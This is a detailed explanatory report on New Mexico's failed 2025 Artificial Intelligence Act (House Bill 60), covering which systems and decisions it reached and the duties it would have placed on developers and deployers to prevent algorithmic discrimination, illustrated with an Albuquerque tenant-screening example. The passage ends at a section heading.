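# New Mexico House Bill 60 (2025), the Artificial Intelligence Act: what it would have required

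## Which AI systems, decisions and organizations the bill covered

House Bill 60, the Artificial Intelligence Act, was a bill in the New Mexico Legislature's 2025 session that did not become law. It was meant to protect residents from unlawful discrimination by artificial intelligence (AI) systems that help decide who gets a job, a home, a loan, insurance or medical care. It would have placed duties on the companies that supply these systems and the organizations that use them.

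The bill's sponsor, Representative Christine Chandler, is a Democrat from Los Alamos who has served in the House since 2019 and chairs its Judiciary Committee. Chandler previously worked for 27 years as an attorney at Los Alamos National Laboratory and for four as a legislative analyst, according to the Los Alamos Daily Post's *Christine Chandler Sworn In As House Dist. 43 Representative*. Chandler told a local newspaper that testing for bias mattered because "more companies use AI for screenings for leases, jobs, loans and insurance" (Jones, 2025). A year later, on the television program Report From Santa Fe (*Representative Christine Chandler, Chair of the House Judiciary Committee*, 2026), Chandler described software that screens out applicants because it looks for keywords or because its algorithm has picked up bias from the internet.

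The bill was modeled on Colorado's 2024 AI law, the first comprehensive AI statute in the United States. NM Political Report's *Legislators hear talk on AI transparency measures* (2024) reports that New Mexico House majority staff presented the Colorado law to legislators in July 2024. The hearing also covered House Bill 184 of 2024, a failed New Mexico bill that would have required state agencies to report the AI systems they used. Its drafter, Mark Edwards, recalled how hard it had been to find a definition of bias that everyone could accept. The drafters eventually referred to what the state's Human Rights Act already prohibited.

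HB 60's central term, "algorithmic discrimination," meant "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavors a person because of a protected characteristic, so its meaning would have depended largely on existing discrimination law. Hilla (2025), in the *Fiscal Impact Report* for the Legislative Finance Committee, called the bill "closely aligned" with Colorado's law. Colorado lawmakers have since voted to rewrite that law, according to Denver7's *Colorado lawmakers approve rewrite of landmark AI law addressing algorithmic discrimination*.

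Chandler filed HB 60 on January 9, 2025, with Representatives Andrea Romero, Debra Sariñana and Linda Trujillo as co-sponsors. The bill went to two House committees, and the first, Consumer and Public Affairs, reported it favorably on February 3, according to the log in FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). TCAI, an advocacy group that testified at the hearing, gives the vote as 5–1 in *New Mexico is quietly launching one of the best AI transparency bills* (2025). On February 25 the Judiciary Committee, chaired by Chandler, recommended replacing the filed text with a rewritten version. EPIC (2025), a privacy organization that supported the bill, reported that it would go to the House floor next, but the House never voted on it. BillTrack50 (2025) lists the bill as dead on March 22, the last day of the session, and a successor that Chandler filed for 2026 also stalled.

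The New Mexico Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) therefore exists in two texts, the introduced bill of January and the committee substitute of February. The substitute was the last version and is the better guide to what the law would have been. Under it, an organization would have worked through six questions to learn whether the act applied:

1. Is the product an AI system?
2. Does it bear on a consequential decision about a New Mexico resident?
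3. Does it make that decision, or is its output a substantial factor in it?
4. Does the technology appear on the bill's list of exclusions?
5. Is the organization a developer or a deployer?
6. Does one of the wider exemptions apply?

A product that met the second and third tests and did not fall under the fourth was a "high-risk artificial intelligence system," and most of the bill's duties applied only to these systems. A system could count as high-risk even if nobody suspected it of discriminating.

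Two examples show how the tests would have worked. The first is a landlord in Albuquerque who buys a score that predicts whether an applicant will pay the rent, and considers it alongside pay stubs and references. The second is a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT.

### AI system

The introduced bill covered "any machine-based system" that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations. That definition could arguably include almost any software that calculates something. The substitute bill replaced it with two alternatives.

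One was a "machine learning-based system." The substitute defined machine learning as building "data-derived statistical models" that can draw inferences from "previously unseen data without explicit human instruction." Even a simple regression fitted to old rent payments would seem to qualify, as would a large language model, but a checklist written by a person that deducts ten points for an eviction would not.

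The other alternative was any system that "a developer markets or describes in its technical documentation" as using AI or machine learning. The developer's description was enough, without proof of how the product worked. The handwritten checklist could still have qualified if its developer sold it as AI. Only the developer's claims counted, so a landlord who advertised "AI screening" could not have brought a plain checklist within the act. The tenant score and the chatbot would both have easily passed this first test.

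### Consequential decision

A decision was consequential if it had "a material legal or similarly significant effect" on whether a consumer got any of the following, or on the cost or terms: education enrollment, employment or an employment opportunity, a financial or lending service, health care, housing, insurance, or legal service. "Consumer" meant any resident of New Mexico, including residents who were job applicants or hospital patients. Because cost and terms counted, a landlord who accepted every applicant but charged those with low scores a double deposit would be making consequential decisions.

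The bill covered only what was on the list, which left out some of the best-known disputes over algorithms. The Daily Lobo's *Anti-algorithmic discrimination bill introduced to New Mexico Legislature* (2025) illustrated algorithmic discrimination with COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. HB 60 would not have covered COMPAS, because the seven items on the list did not include bail or sentencing. The list also omitted child protection, though the computer scientist Cristopher Moore, who later testified alongside Chandler, had raised both criminal justice and child protection at the 2024 hearing.

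The introduced bill covered more of education, listing "education enrollment or an educational opportunity." In a *Bill Analysis* for the Legislative Education Study Committee, Bedeaux (2025) warned that the bill did not define "educational opportunity," which might include career-counseling software, scholarship awards, school budgeting and even a school's strategic planning. The Judiciary Committee deleted that phrase. Bedeaux's second *Bill Analysis* (2025), dated the day the committee reported the substitute, still repeats the warning and so overstates the bill's reach into schools. The substitute's wording covers a university that uses AI to score applicants for admission, but not a school that uses it to plan its budget. Whether it covers scholarships is less clear, since an award changes what enrollment costs.

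By contrast, the substitute broadened the definition of health care. It added enrollment in clinical trials, as well as hospice care, which lawyers at the state Health Care Authority had asked for in comments sent to the legislature in the authority's *Agency Bill Analysis* (Curry and Thackaberry, 2025).

### Substantial factor

Few organizations let software make such decisions alone, so much of the bill's reach depended on how much influence a system needed to have to be covered. Under the introduced bill, a factor was substantial if an AI system generated it, it assisted in making the decision, and it was "capable of altering, advising or influencing" the outcome. Alternatively, the test was met if the organization used the system's output as "a basis, partial basis or recommendation" for the decision.

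Wilson (2025), writing for the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade association of roughly 375 companies, told the first committee's chair on January 30 that this definition was "very broad." Wilson proposed instead the definition in a Virginia bill, HB 2094, which required the AI-generated factor to be "the principal basis" for the decision as well as capable of altering it. Consumer Reports' *House Bill 60* (2025), a letter of support to the Judiciary Committee, praised the New Mexico bill's "strong definitions."

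The committee accepted only a small part of what SIIA wanted. It struck the first route, so a system was no longer covered merely because it could influence a decision. The remaining route required a "decision, score, label, prediction or recommendation" that serves as "a basis or partial basis" for the decision, and "partial" is a much lower threshold than "principal." If the Albuquerque landlord gave the score a third of the weight and relied on income and references for the rest, Virginia's wording would probably not cover the landlord, but the substitute would have, because it set no minimum weight. A landlord who received the score and ignored it would have had a better case for not being covered, though it might have been hard to prove.

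Human involvement in a decision did not by itself exclude an AI system from the bill. Curry and Thackaberry wrote that none of the Health Care Authority's AI was high-risk, because the technology "may provide information to assist in decision making" but does not make decisions. However, the introduced bill expressly counted factors that assist in decisions. Under the substitute, whether a system was high-risk would have depended on the form of the information it provided and how staff used it. For example, a risk score that a caseworker relied on in part would have been a substantial factor, even if the caseworker made the decision.

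Wilson also complained that the bill lacked the exemptions for "sufficient human review" and preparatory tasks found in the European Union's AI Act. The complaint about human review was not quite right, because the introduced bill excluded systems that detect patterns in past decisions, so long as they were not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without sufficient human review." It also excluded systems intended to "perform a narrow procedural task." The substitute removed both exclusions, which left SIIA further from what it wanted on this point. For example, if a tool checked rental applications for missing pages and the landlord rejected whatever it marked "incomplete," its maker could have called that a narrow procedural task under the January bill. By the end of February that exclusion was gone, and the bill would have covered the tool because its label served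 as the basis for a housing decision.

### Excluded technologies

Both texts also listed technologies that were not high-risk, but the lists worked differently. The introduced bill excluded its 18 entries "unless the technologies make or are a substantial factor in making a consequential decision." The main definition already left out systems that did neither, so the list excluded nothing more.

The substitute dropped the condition and excluded all 17 entries on its list outright. Most are basic computing tools and services, such as firewalls, web hosting, data storage, spam filters and spell checkers. In one entry, "transcription and transition technology," the word "transition" looks like a mistake for "translation."

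Two other exclusions could have mattered a good deal. An earlier version did not exclude "anti-fraud technology" if it used facial recognition or contributed to a consequential decision, but the substitute removed both limits. A model that caused a rental application to be rejected by flagging it as probably fraudulent would therefore have fallen outside the bill, however badly it treated one ethnic group. The exclusion for "databases" was also unqualified. If it covered every database, it made the next entry largely redundant, since that entry covered a "database, spreadsheet or other technology that does no more than organize data" the deployer already holds. A tenant-screening vendor might have tried to claim either exclusion, but a product designed to predict missed rent is hard to describe as a database or a fraud filter, so the Albuquerque score would most likely have remained high-risk.

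Whether the bill covered chatbots depends on the last entry. Bedeaux concluded in a second analysis that the revised bill "appears to exempt generative AI systems," including ChatGPT, and treated this as fixing a flaw. Bedeaux had argued in January that, under the introduced bill, a single person using ChatGPT to make a consequential decision might have turned the whole product into a high-risk system, with new duties for its maker, OpenAI, and for everyone else using it.

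The exclusion is narrower than Bedeaux's summary, which quotes it without the word "solely" and does not mention its conditions. The substitute required all of the following:

- The technology communicates with consumers "solely in spoken or written natural language," in order to inform them, make referrals or recommendations and answer questions. A chatbot that also produces images, or that returns numerical scores to another program, fits this badly.
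- It is subject to the deployer's accepted use policy, "as explicitly accepted by the consumer." The policy "may prohibit" certain content but need not. The introduced bill had insisted on a policy against discriminatory or harmful content.
- Nobody uses it to take "any autonomous action without consumer intervention." An assistant that answers a renter's questions passes, and one that sends out rejection letters by itself does not.

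A property company that puts a chatbot on its website to tell renters which apartments are available would have met these conditions once each renter had clicked to accept the policy. The result would have been different if a landlord pasted three applications into the same chatbot and asked which tenant to choose. Its recommendation would have been at least part of the basis for a housing decision, and the applicants would not have conversed with the chatbot or accepted any policy. The landlord's own acceptance of the chatbot company's terms would not have been enough, even though a landlord who lives in New Mexico is literally a "consumer", because the policy had to be the deployer's and the landlord is the deployer here. The better reading is that the exclusion protected chatbots that talk to the public, but not every use of the model behind them. On that reading, Bedeaux's January worry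 remained, because the substitute still had no rule on whether one such use made the whole product high-risk.

### Developers, deployers and public bodies

The introduced bill defined "deploy" as "to use an artificial intelligence system" and a deployer as anyone who did so. Bedeaux observed that this could cover students and teachers, who would then have to write risk-management policies and publish websites, and suggested limiting the word to those who host a system or make it available to others. The substitute adopted part of this suggestion, redefining "deploy" as to "put into effect, host or otherwise commercialize" a system. But it defined a deployer as a person or public entity that "deploys or uses" a high-risk system to make a consequential decision affecting a consumer in New Mexico. A student using AI to write an essay would therefore not have been covered, but a landlord using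 a high-risk system to make such a decision would have been, regardless of how many units they owned. Small deployers still fell under the definition, though they could have been exempt from one duty, the recurring impact assessment.

The substitute defined a developer as a person or entity "doing business in New Mexico" that either made an AI system publicly available there or deliberately and materially modified one in a way that created a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination. Changes from the system's own continued learning did not count. The tenant-screening vendor is a developer because it makes its system publicly available. A software company that adapts a general-purpose language model to rank job applicants is also a developer if the change creates such a risk. The introduced bill had covered anyone who "develops" a system. The new wording may have left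 a gap, since a firm that builds a hiring tool for a single client, or for itself, has not obviously made it publicly available.

Whether the bill covered public bodies was in dispute from the start. The introduced bill referred only to a "person," but Hilla reports that the technology, health care and higher education departments all read it as covering state agencies. Leakakos (2025), in the Higher Education Department's *Agency Bill Analysis*, expected public universities to count as deployers when they used AI to help with admissions or student health care, and possibly as developers when their researchers built such systems.

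The Department of Information Technology wanted agencies excluded from the bill. In the department's *Agency Bill Analysis*, Clack (2025) argued that the high-risk definition might cover "nearly all generative artificial intelligence systems" that public bodies deployed, and that without new funding the act could keep agencies from adopting AI for licensing or benefits. The estimate looks high, because government benefits were not one of the seven categories. A benefits system would have counted as high-risk only if the decision also concerned a listed category, such as health care or housing.

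Clack's proposed amendment would have exempted state agencies from HB 60 and put them under separate rules. Before developing or deploying any AI system, an agency would have had to submit a plan covering its operational, financial and technical risks to the technology department and the Office of Cybersecurity, and wait for approval. The two offices would also have written rules on bias mitigation, privacy and annual reviews, and each would have needed one more employee. The amendment was stricter than HB 60 in one respect, because it required advance approval for every AI system, including those that weren't high-risk. But it didn't require agencies to notify residents of AI-assisted decisions or let residents appeal them.

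The Judiciary Committee wrote "public entity" into the definition of deployer, the reverse of what the department had asked. Bedeaux contrasted this with Colorado's law, which covered only persons "doing business in this state" and so apparently left out state agencies. New Mexico's substitute used similar words for developers, so it is less certain that an agency building its own system would have had a developer's duties.

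### Wider exemptions

Section 12 of the substitute could still protect an organization that met all the tests above. Much of the section covers uncontroversial activities, including complying with other laws, defending legal claims, scientific research, product recalls and pre-market testing. Mendez (2025), in an *Agency Bill Analysis* by staff of the New Mexico Department of Justice, warned that the protection for complying with "municipal laws" might let a city alter or constrain the act within city limits, but the substitute kept that wording.

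The act would not have applied to AI systems to the extent that the federal government used them, or to work under a federal contract, except for high-risk systems that help decide employment or housing. A contractor running a federal laboratory would have had to comply when it screened job applicants with AI. The act would also have exempted systems that a federal agency had authorized, if they met federal standards at least substantially equivalent to the act's own. The introduced bill also exempted certain AI-generated health care recommendations by entities covered by federal health insurance law, but the substitute dropped that exemption. The heading of Section 12 still mentions "insurance providers," but the section does not exempt them.

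The act would have treated banks, savings institutions, credit unions, and their affiliates and subsidiaries as compliant if they were subject to prudential regulation (supervision of their financial soundness) under federal or another state's laws that also governed high-risk AI. Those laws had to be substantially equivalent to the act or stricter. At a minimum, they had to require regular audits for discrimination and the mitigation of any that an AI system caused. The substitute extended this treatment to regulated service providers and specified that the other laws must also require notice to consumers about the system and its role in the decision.

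Anyone claiming an exemption under Section 12 would have had to "bear the burden of demonstrating that the action qualifies for the exemption." A bank would have had to prove that the federal rules it followed were equivalent to the bill's, and a contractor would have had to prove that its work fell under a federal contract. This requirement did not apply to the exclusions in the bill's definitions, and the bill left open who would have had to prove that a product was anti-fraud technology or an excluded type of chatbot.

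## What developers of AI systems would have had to do

Most of the duties for the vendor of the Albuquerque tenant score were in Sections 3 and 4 of the New Mexico Legislature's *House Judiciary Committee Substitute for House Bill 60* (2025). The vendor would have had to use reasonable care against discrimination, give its customers a file of technical information, publish a summary on its website, and report when it learned that the score had probably discriminated. These duties would have applied only to high-risk systems. A separate duty in Section 10, to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, would also have covered ordinary chatbots.

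### The duty of reasonable care

Reasonable care is the usual standard in negligence law. A court compares what a company did with what a sensible company would have done in its place. Colorado's 2024 act used the same standard.

Section 3 limited the developer's duty to "known or foreseeable risks" of algorithmic discrimination arising from "intended and contracted uses" of the system. Suppose the vendor licensed its score only for accepting or rejecting tenants, and a landlord used it to set deposits. The vendor would have had no duty of care over the deposits, even if it could have guessed that some landlords would use the score this way. The landlord would have had that duty, because Section 5 covered known or reasonably foreseeable risks from any type of use by a deployer. Section 3 leaves out the word "reasonably," which Colorado's text has for both developers and deployers. The omission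 was probably accidental, but a court could have read it as making developers responsible for more remote risks.

Neither text defines reasonable care. A developer could not have learned from the bill how much testing was enough, how often to repeat it, or how large a gap between groups was acceptable. The New Mexico Department of Justice (the Department), which the attorney general heads, would have had to write rules by January 1, 2027, and those rules might have clarified the duty. But the bill expressly called for standards only for deployers' risk-management policies. Leakakos objected that the main proactive duty was to use reasonable care, "reasonable care itself being imprecise," and that residents would have to raise concerns about bias they might not know had occurred.

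The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) gave developers some protection against this uncertainty by creating a rebuttable presumption. If a developer made the required disclosures and followed the attorney general's rules, a court hearing an enforcement action would presume that it had used reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise. New Mexico's introduced bill mentions such a presumption but never creates one. Under Section 13, an "affirmative defense or rebuttable presumption established by" the act applies only when the Department sues. The phrase looks like a leftover from drafting, and the Judiciary Committee's substitute only partly fixed it, changing it to "affirmative defense presumption," which has no clear meaning. A New Mexico vendor that had produced every required document could have offered them as evidence of care, but no court would have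 had to presume from them that the vendor had used reasonable care.

Two of the bill's supporters thought the standard too weak. In *H.B. 60, the New Mexico Artificial Intelligence Act*, Williams (2025) told the Judiciary Committee that EPIC would prefer the bill to "prohibit algorithmic discrimination outright." Consumer Reports wanted a ban on selling or using products that cause algorithmic discrimination. It argued that a ban would fit existing civil rights law, prevent confusion over legal standards when enforcers bring cases, and make clear that "no amount of discrimination is legal," however careful the company had been. SIIA, representing the software industry, wanted something much narrower and recommended in its letter that AI legislation focus on "those that misuse AI tools to intentionally cause harm to consumers."

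The choice of standard would have determined what the Department had to prove. If the tenant score rejected Hispanic applicants more often than other applicants who were just as likely to pay, a ban would have required the Department to show that the score caused an unlawful disparity, and the vendor's diligence would not have been a defense. Under a law limited to intentional harm, the Department would have needed evidence that someone intended the harm, which is rarely found in a statistical model. Consumer Reports observed that discrimination cases were already hard to bring because AI can replace human decision-makers who have intent.

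Under HB 60, the Department would have had to show that the risk was known or foreseeable and that the vendor did less about it than it reasonably should have. A ban would require the Department to prove less, but the care standard is easier to enforce in one respect. Because Section 3 concerns protection from risks, a vendor that never tested its score could arguably have breached the duty before anyone found an applicant it had harmed. Consumer Reports worried that careful companies would escape liability. Section 13 partly addressed this by leaving other legal claims intact, so a landlord who had used reasonable care could still have lost a case under existing discrimination law.

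Sandia National Laboratories, a federal research center in Albuquerque, told legislative analysts that no best practices existed for detecting and mitigating bias, and that the metrics for measuring it were "inconsistent and sometimes conflicting," Hilla reports. A ban would not have solved this problem. To see how metrics can conflict, suppose a landlord has 100 applicants from each of two ethnic groups, and 80 in the first and 60 in the second would pay their rent on time. Using a score that predicted this perfectly, the landlord would approve exactly those 140 people. The landlord would make no errors about either group but would approve 80% of one and 60% of the other. To approve 70% of each, the landlord would have to turn away ten reliable tenants from the first group and accept ten from the second who would miss payments.

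A vendor sued over such a score could have argued that it acted reasonably because it tested for errors and found none. The Department would have needed an expert to explain why a careful company would have compared approval rates instead. Under a ban, the parties would still have argued over which disparity was unlawful, but it would not have mattered whether the vendor chose its metric in good faith. Hayne (2025), in an *Agency Bill Analysis* for the state's Administrative Office of the Courts, found it unclear how anyone could prove that discriminatory incidents "exist or not exist," since the bill set no minimum standards for testing.

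Colorado's courts will not settle what reasonable care means under the 2024 act because Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on May 14, 2026, before the act took effect. The new law dropped the duty of care for developers and deployers, according to Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026). EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* listed the duty among the "important safety and testing requirements" the state had given up, so the group evidently thought it much better than nothing.

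### Documentation for customers and the public

Section 3 would have required a developer to provide documentation for each high-risk system to its "recipients," meaning the deployers and other developers that received the system from that developer. A company that built a system only for its own use would have had no recipients, so it would not have had to provide these documents to anyone.

The first document was a general summary of the system's reasonably foreseeable uses and its known harmful or inappropriate uses. Here the bill asked for more than it did under the duty of care. The tenant-score vendor might not have owed any care over a landlord's use of the score to set deposits, but if that use was reasonably foreseeable, the summary had to describe it. The rest of the documentation had to cover:

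- the system's purpose, benefits, intended uses and intended outputs;
- its known or reasonably foreseeable limitations, including the risk of algorithmic discrimination from its intended use;
- how the developer evaluated it for performance and bias before supplying it, with the metrics, how the developer measured them, any independent studies, and whether those studies were public or peer-reviewed;
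- how the developer examined its data sources for suitability and bias, and what it did to reduce the risk of discrimination;
- how the deployer should use and monitor the system, and anything else the deployer needed to understand the outputs or comply with the act.

The documentation would also have had to include a "high-level summary" of the training data. Colorado's act did not define this phrase, but New Mexico's bill listed eight kinds of information to include and let the Department add more. The tenant-score vendor would have had to say where its rental records came from, whether it had bought or licensed them, what years and regions they covered, how it had cleaned and labeled them, and which facts about an applicant the score used. It would also have had to say whether the data included anything protected by copyright, trademark or patent, which has no obvious connection with discrimination.

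The demographic item was probably the most useful for spotting bias. The vendor would have had to give the proportion of each age, ethnic, gender or racial group in each dataset, so a landlord could have seen, for instance, that the score was based on data from very few Native American renters. Curry and Thackaberry reported that lawyers at the Health Care Authority wanted this item to include every characteristic that discrimination law protects, but the substitute kept the four, so the vendor would not have had to give the proportion of renters with disabilities. Some developers might have been unable to report even the four. A company that builds a hiring tool on a large language model cannot readily count the ethnic groups represented in text from the web, and this part of Section 3 made no exception for information a developer could not find out.

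Developers would also have had to supply, "to the extent feasible," the information that deployers needed for their impact assessments, the recurring reviews of each high-risk system. Under the bill as introduced, this information had to include "model cards, dataset cards or previous impact assessments." Model cards and dataset cards are short documents in which developers describe a model or a collection of data. The Authority's lawyers pointed out that the bill defined neither term. The word "or" suggested that any one of the three would have been enough.

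The substitute replaced the cards with a list of required information:

- the system's name and version, with a brief description;
- its intended use;
- information about the training data, including its demographic composition, sources, collection methods, preprocessing, potential biases and known limitations;
- the limitations or risks of using the system;
- any relevant earlier impact assessments.

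This was clearer than the January wording, except for the item on training data, which also included "all model input data and training data." Read literally, that could have required developers to hand over the data itself, including the rental histories of thousands of strangers. The better reading is that a description would have been enough, because the item begins with "information about the data set."

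The public would have seen much less. A developer would have had to post a statement or inventory on its website summarizing the types of high-risk systems it currently offered and how it managed their discrimination risks. The bill required only types, not a list of every high-risk system as Hilla's summary says, so the vendor might have needed only an entry for "tenant-screening scores" and a paragraph about testing. The developer would have had to keep the statement accurate and update it within 90 days of any deliberate change that created a new discrimination risk. Adding eviction records to the score could have counted as such a change. Section 3 set no deadline for revising the documentation that customers already had.

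Colorado has since cut back its own version of these duties. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* lists training-data summaries and the public inventory among the requirements that the state's 2026 law replaced.

### When a system appeared to have discriminated

A "risk incident" would have occurred when a developer discovered, or learned from a deployer's credible report, that the developer's high-risk system had caused algorithmic discrimination or was reasonably likely to have done so. A rejected tenant's complaint or a newspaper investigation would not have counted as a deployer's report, though it might have led the developer to discover the problem itself. The definition was somewhat broader than Colorado's, which counted a developer's discovery only if it came through "ongoing testing and analysis."

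The developer would then have had 90 days to notify the Department and every recipient it knew of. If the tenant-score vendor made its discovery on March 1, its deadline would have been May 30. Colorado's act also required developers to disclose "without unreasonable delay," but New Mexico's did not, so the vendor could have waited until the last day while landlords kept using the score. Section 4 would not have required the vendor to notify the rejected applicants.

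Section 4 would have required the vendor to disclose "the known and foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination" that may arise from the system's intended uses. It would not have expressly required the vendor to disclose what had happened, how many people it had affected, or what the vendor planned to do about it, though the Department could have asked for some of this in the form it prescribed. Section 4 also would not have required the vendor to withdraw or repair the score. But after the discovery the risk would have been known, and a vendor that kept selling the product unchanged would have had trouble claiming reasonable care.

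After a risk incident, the developer would have had to send the disclosure to the known recipients, but neither version of Section 4 required it to name them to the state. It would have had to give the Department the documentation only if asked, and then within 90 days of the request. The Department could have asked at any time, even without a risk incident. If it had waited for the vendor's notice on May 30 and asked that day, it might not have seen the documents until August 28. The Daily Lobo reported incorrectly that after a risk incident the developer would have to give the state a "comprehensive list of all known users" and all the documentation it had given them, within 90 days.

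The process depended partly on deployers, but no provision required a deployer to alert the developer. A deployer that discovered discrimination would have had to tell the Department, but the Department had no express duty to pass the report on. A landlord could therefore have reported a biased score to the state without the developer or the other landlords using it finding out. Developers could have required deployers to report problems to them by contract. They had an incentive to do so under the introduced bill, because encouraging feedback could have helped them qualify for an affirmative defense, but the substitute removed that incentive.

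Curry and Thackaberry noted that the bill gave no criteria for detecting an incident, and the substitute added none. Because bias metrics conflict, a landlord and a vendor could have looked at the same approval rates and disagreed about whether the 90 days had begun. Leakakos raised the related problem of "black-box" systems, which even their developers may not fully understand. Leakakos read the bill as requiring an investigation after a credible report, but Section 4 required only disclosure, so the bill would not have outlawed such systems. Still, a vendor that could not explain its score would have found it harder to tell whether a disparity was discrimination or had a lawful cause.

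### Telling people that they are dealing with an AI

Section 10 would have applied to any AI system "intended to interact with consumers," whether or not it was high-risk. A chatbot, for example, would have needed a notice telling consumers that they were talking to an AI.

The introduced bill placed this duty on developers alone and waived it where the AI would be "obvious to a reasonable person." The substitute added deployers, as the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) had, and deleted the exception. Even a person who deliberately opened ChatGPT would have had to be told it was AI. Section 10 prescribed no form of notice, so a label on the screen would presumably have been enough.

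Only users of high-risk systems counted as deployers, so adding deployers changed less than it seems to. A furniture store with a customer-service chatbot would not have been a deployer, but it might have had to give notice as a developer because it made the chatbot publicly available. The company that supplied the chatbot would probably have been a developer too, and the bill did not specify which of them should give the notice.

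### Trade secrets and public records

A developer could have left three kinds of information out of the disclosures described above: trade secrets, information that state or federal law protects from disclosure, and information that would create a security risk to the developer. Information counted as a trade secret if it had economic value because competitors did not know it and its owner made reasonable efforts to keep it secret. The formula behind the tenant score would probably have qualified.

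Under Section 11 of the introduced bill, a company that withheld a trade secret or legally protected information would have had to notify "a consumer" and state its basis for withholding it. The substitute required notice to "all affected consumers" and disclosure of all unprotected information. The notice requirement fits a landlord who withholds information from an applicant better than it fits a vendor. A vendor that left its data sources out of the documentation it gave a landlord would have had to notify tenants whose names it might not know, but Section 11 did not expressly require it to tell the landlord. Information withheld for security reasons would have required no notice, because that ground appears in Section 4, not Section 11.

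Mendez, writing for the Department's staff, pointed out that the introduced bill let companies mark what they sent to the Department as "proprietary information or a trade secret," while New Mexico's Inspection of Public Records Act expressly protects only trade secrets. Mendez recommended either exempting proprietary information explicitly or deleting the term, and the committee deleted it. The change probably mattered little to developers, because Section 4 already exempted their whole disclosure, notice or submission from public-records requests, and the substitute kept that exemption. A vendor's risk-incident notice, for example, would have been exempt even if it contained no secrets.

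The Authority's lawyers doubted that documentation sent to every customer could be a trade secret, since it is "necessarily widely disclosed." Confidentiality agreements might have answered that objection. Section 4 limited oversight more seriously by entitling the Department only to a copy of what recipients had already received. If the vendor had withheld its data sources from the landlord as a trade secret, the Department could not have obtained them through that section either.

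## What organizations using AI for decisions would have had to do

An organization that relied on a vendor's system would have had its own duties as a deployer. Under Sections 5 to 9 of the New Mexico Legislature's committee substitute, it would have had to adopt a risk management policy, assess each high-risk system every year, describe its systems on its website, notify people before using AI to make decisions about them, and explain any decision that went against them. These requirements would have been in addition to the general duty of reasonable care.

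An invented example shows what this would have meant in practice. A property manager in Albuquerque has 60 full-time employees and buys a tenant score from a vendor. It uses the score to help screen 400 applicants a year, all of them New Mexico residents, and on June 12 it rejects one. Assuming that the act and the Department's rules were already in force, the manager would have owed the following:

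| When | What the manager would have owed | Who would have received it |
|---|---|---|
| As long as it uses the score | A risk management policy and program | The Department, on request |
| As long as it uses the score, with updates at least once a year | A summary on its website | Applicants and the public |
| Before it uses the score on an applicant | A notice about the score, 400 times a year | Each applicant |
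| Once a year | An impact assessment | The Department, on request |
| After June 12, with no fixed deadline | A statement of reasons, and a chance to correct data and appeal | The rejected applicant |
| By November 30, if the vendor substantially modifies the score on September 1 | A new impact assessment | The Department, on request |
| By December 30 at the latest, if the manager discovers on October 1 that the score has discriminated | A report of the discovery | The Department |

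### The risk management policy

The policy would have had to set out the principles, processes and personnel that the manager used to identify, document and reduce the risk of algorithmic discrimination. For example, it might have specified which employee compares approval rates across ethnic groups, how often, and who can suspend the score. The manager would have had to review and update the policy regularly while using the score.

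The policy would also have had to meet standards set by Department rule. Section 5 made no exception for small deployers, so even a landlord with one building would have needed a policy, unless the rules were more lenient.

The policy had to govern the manager's "deployment" of the score, and Section 6 required an impact assessment only for systems "deployed by the deployer." The committee substitute's definition of "deploy" included putting a system into effect, which a company does when it starts scoring applicants. The definition did not mention use, so a manager might still have argued that it used the score without deploying it, but that argument is weak.

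### The impact assessment

The manager would have had to assess the score every year, and again within 90 days of any deliberate and material change that created a new discrimination risk. Section 6 did not require an assessment before the first use, so the manager could apparently have scored a full year's applicants before finishing one. The assessment had to cover seven subjects, to the extent that the manager reasonably knew the information or could get it:

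1. the system's intended uses, the settings in which the deployer uses it, and its benefits;
2. any known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, and what the deployer has done about them;
3. the categories of data the system takes in and the outputs it produces;
4. the categories of any data that went into customizing it;
5. the metrics for its performance and known limitations, including whether the evaluation used test data, whether those data came from New Mexico or other states, the proportion of each age, ethnic, gender or racial group in them, and any independent studies;
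6. any measures to make the system's use transparent, such as telling applicants about it;
7. monitoring and safeguards after deployment, including human oversight.

The fifth item required much more than the Colorado law it was modeled on (Colorado General Assembly, 2024), which required only "any metrics" used to evaluate performance and known limitations. The New Mexico version could have revealed that a vendor had tested its score only on renters in other states. But it required only a description of any testing that had been done. If nobody had checked the score for bias, the assessment could have recorded that and still been complete, although the manager would then have had trouble showing reasonable care.

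An assessment after a modification would also have had to disclose how closely the deployer's use had matched the developer's intended uses. Annual assessments would not have needed this disclosure, although Bedeaux lists it as part of every assessment.

Deployers could have missed the deadline for a new assessment after a modification, because the 90 days ran from the change itself. If the vendor added eviction records to the score on September 1, the manager's new assessment would have been due by November 30. The vendor would have had until the same day to update its website, and no provision required it to tell its customers sooner. Under Colorado's law, the 90 days began only when the modified system became available. A New Mexico deployer could have protected itself by planning ahead, since a change did not count as a modification if the deployer had decided on it in an earlier assessment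 or the system's technical documentation included it.

Two provisions would have reduced the assessment work. One assessment could have covered a set of "comparable" high-risk systems, though the bill did not define "comparable." An assessment prepared under another law would also have counted if it was reasonably similar in scope and effect and met all of Section 6's requirements. Colorado's law required only the similarity, so a deployer there could have reused an assessment that lacked one or two of the required items.

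The property manager could not have completed much of the list alone, because only the vendor would know how it had built and tested the score. The committee added two provisions for deployers in this position. They could use the developer's documentation to complete an item, as long as they had not modified it. They also had to include a statement detailing any part of the assessment that depended on developer information outside their control. These changes were fair to the manager, but they meant that an assessment might consist largely of the vendor's own account of its product. If the vendor withheld its data sources as a trade secret, the assessment would have included only a note that they were missing.

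The committee also added a provision that would have required deployers to use reasonable efforts to mitigate the effects of algorithmic discrimination if they had "cause to believe" it existed. An unexplained gap in approval rates between two ethnic groups might have triggered this duty, even if the deployer had not established that the gap was unlawful.

Deployers would have had to keep every assessment and its related records for at least three years after the system's final deployment. A manager that used the score from 2027 to 2035 would have had to keep the 2027 assessment until 2038. Section 6 would also have required one review of each deployed system, 120 days after the Department issued its rules, to ensure that it was not causing discrimination. Colorado's act required such a review every year.

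### The small-deployer exemption

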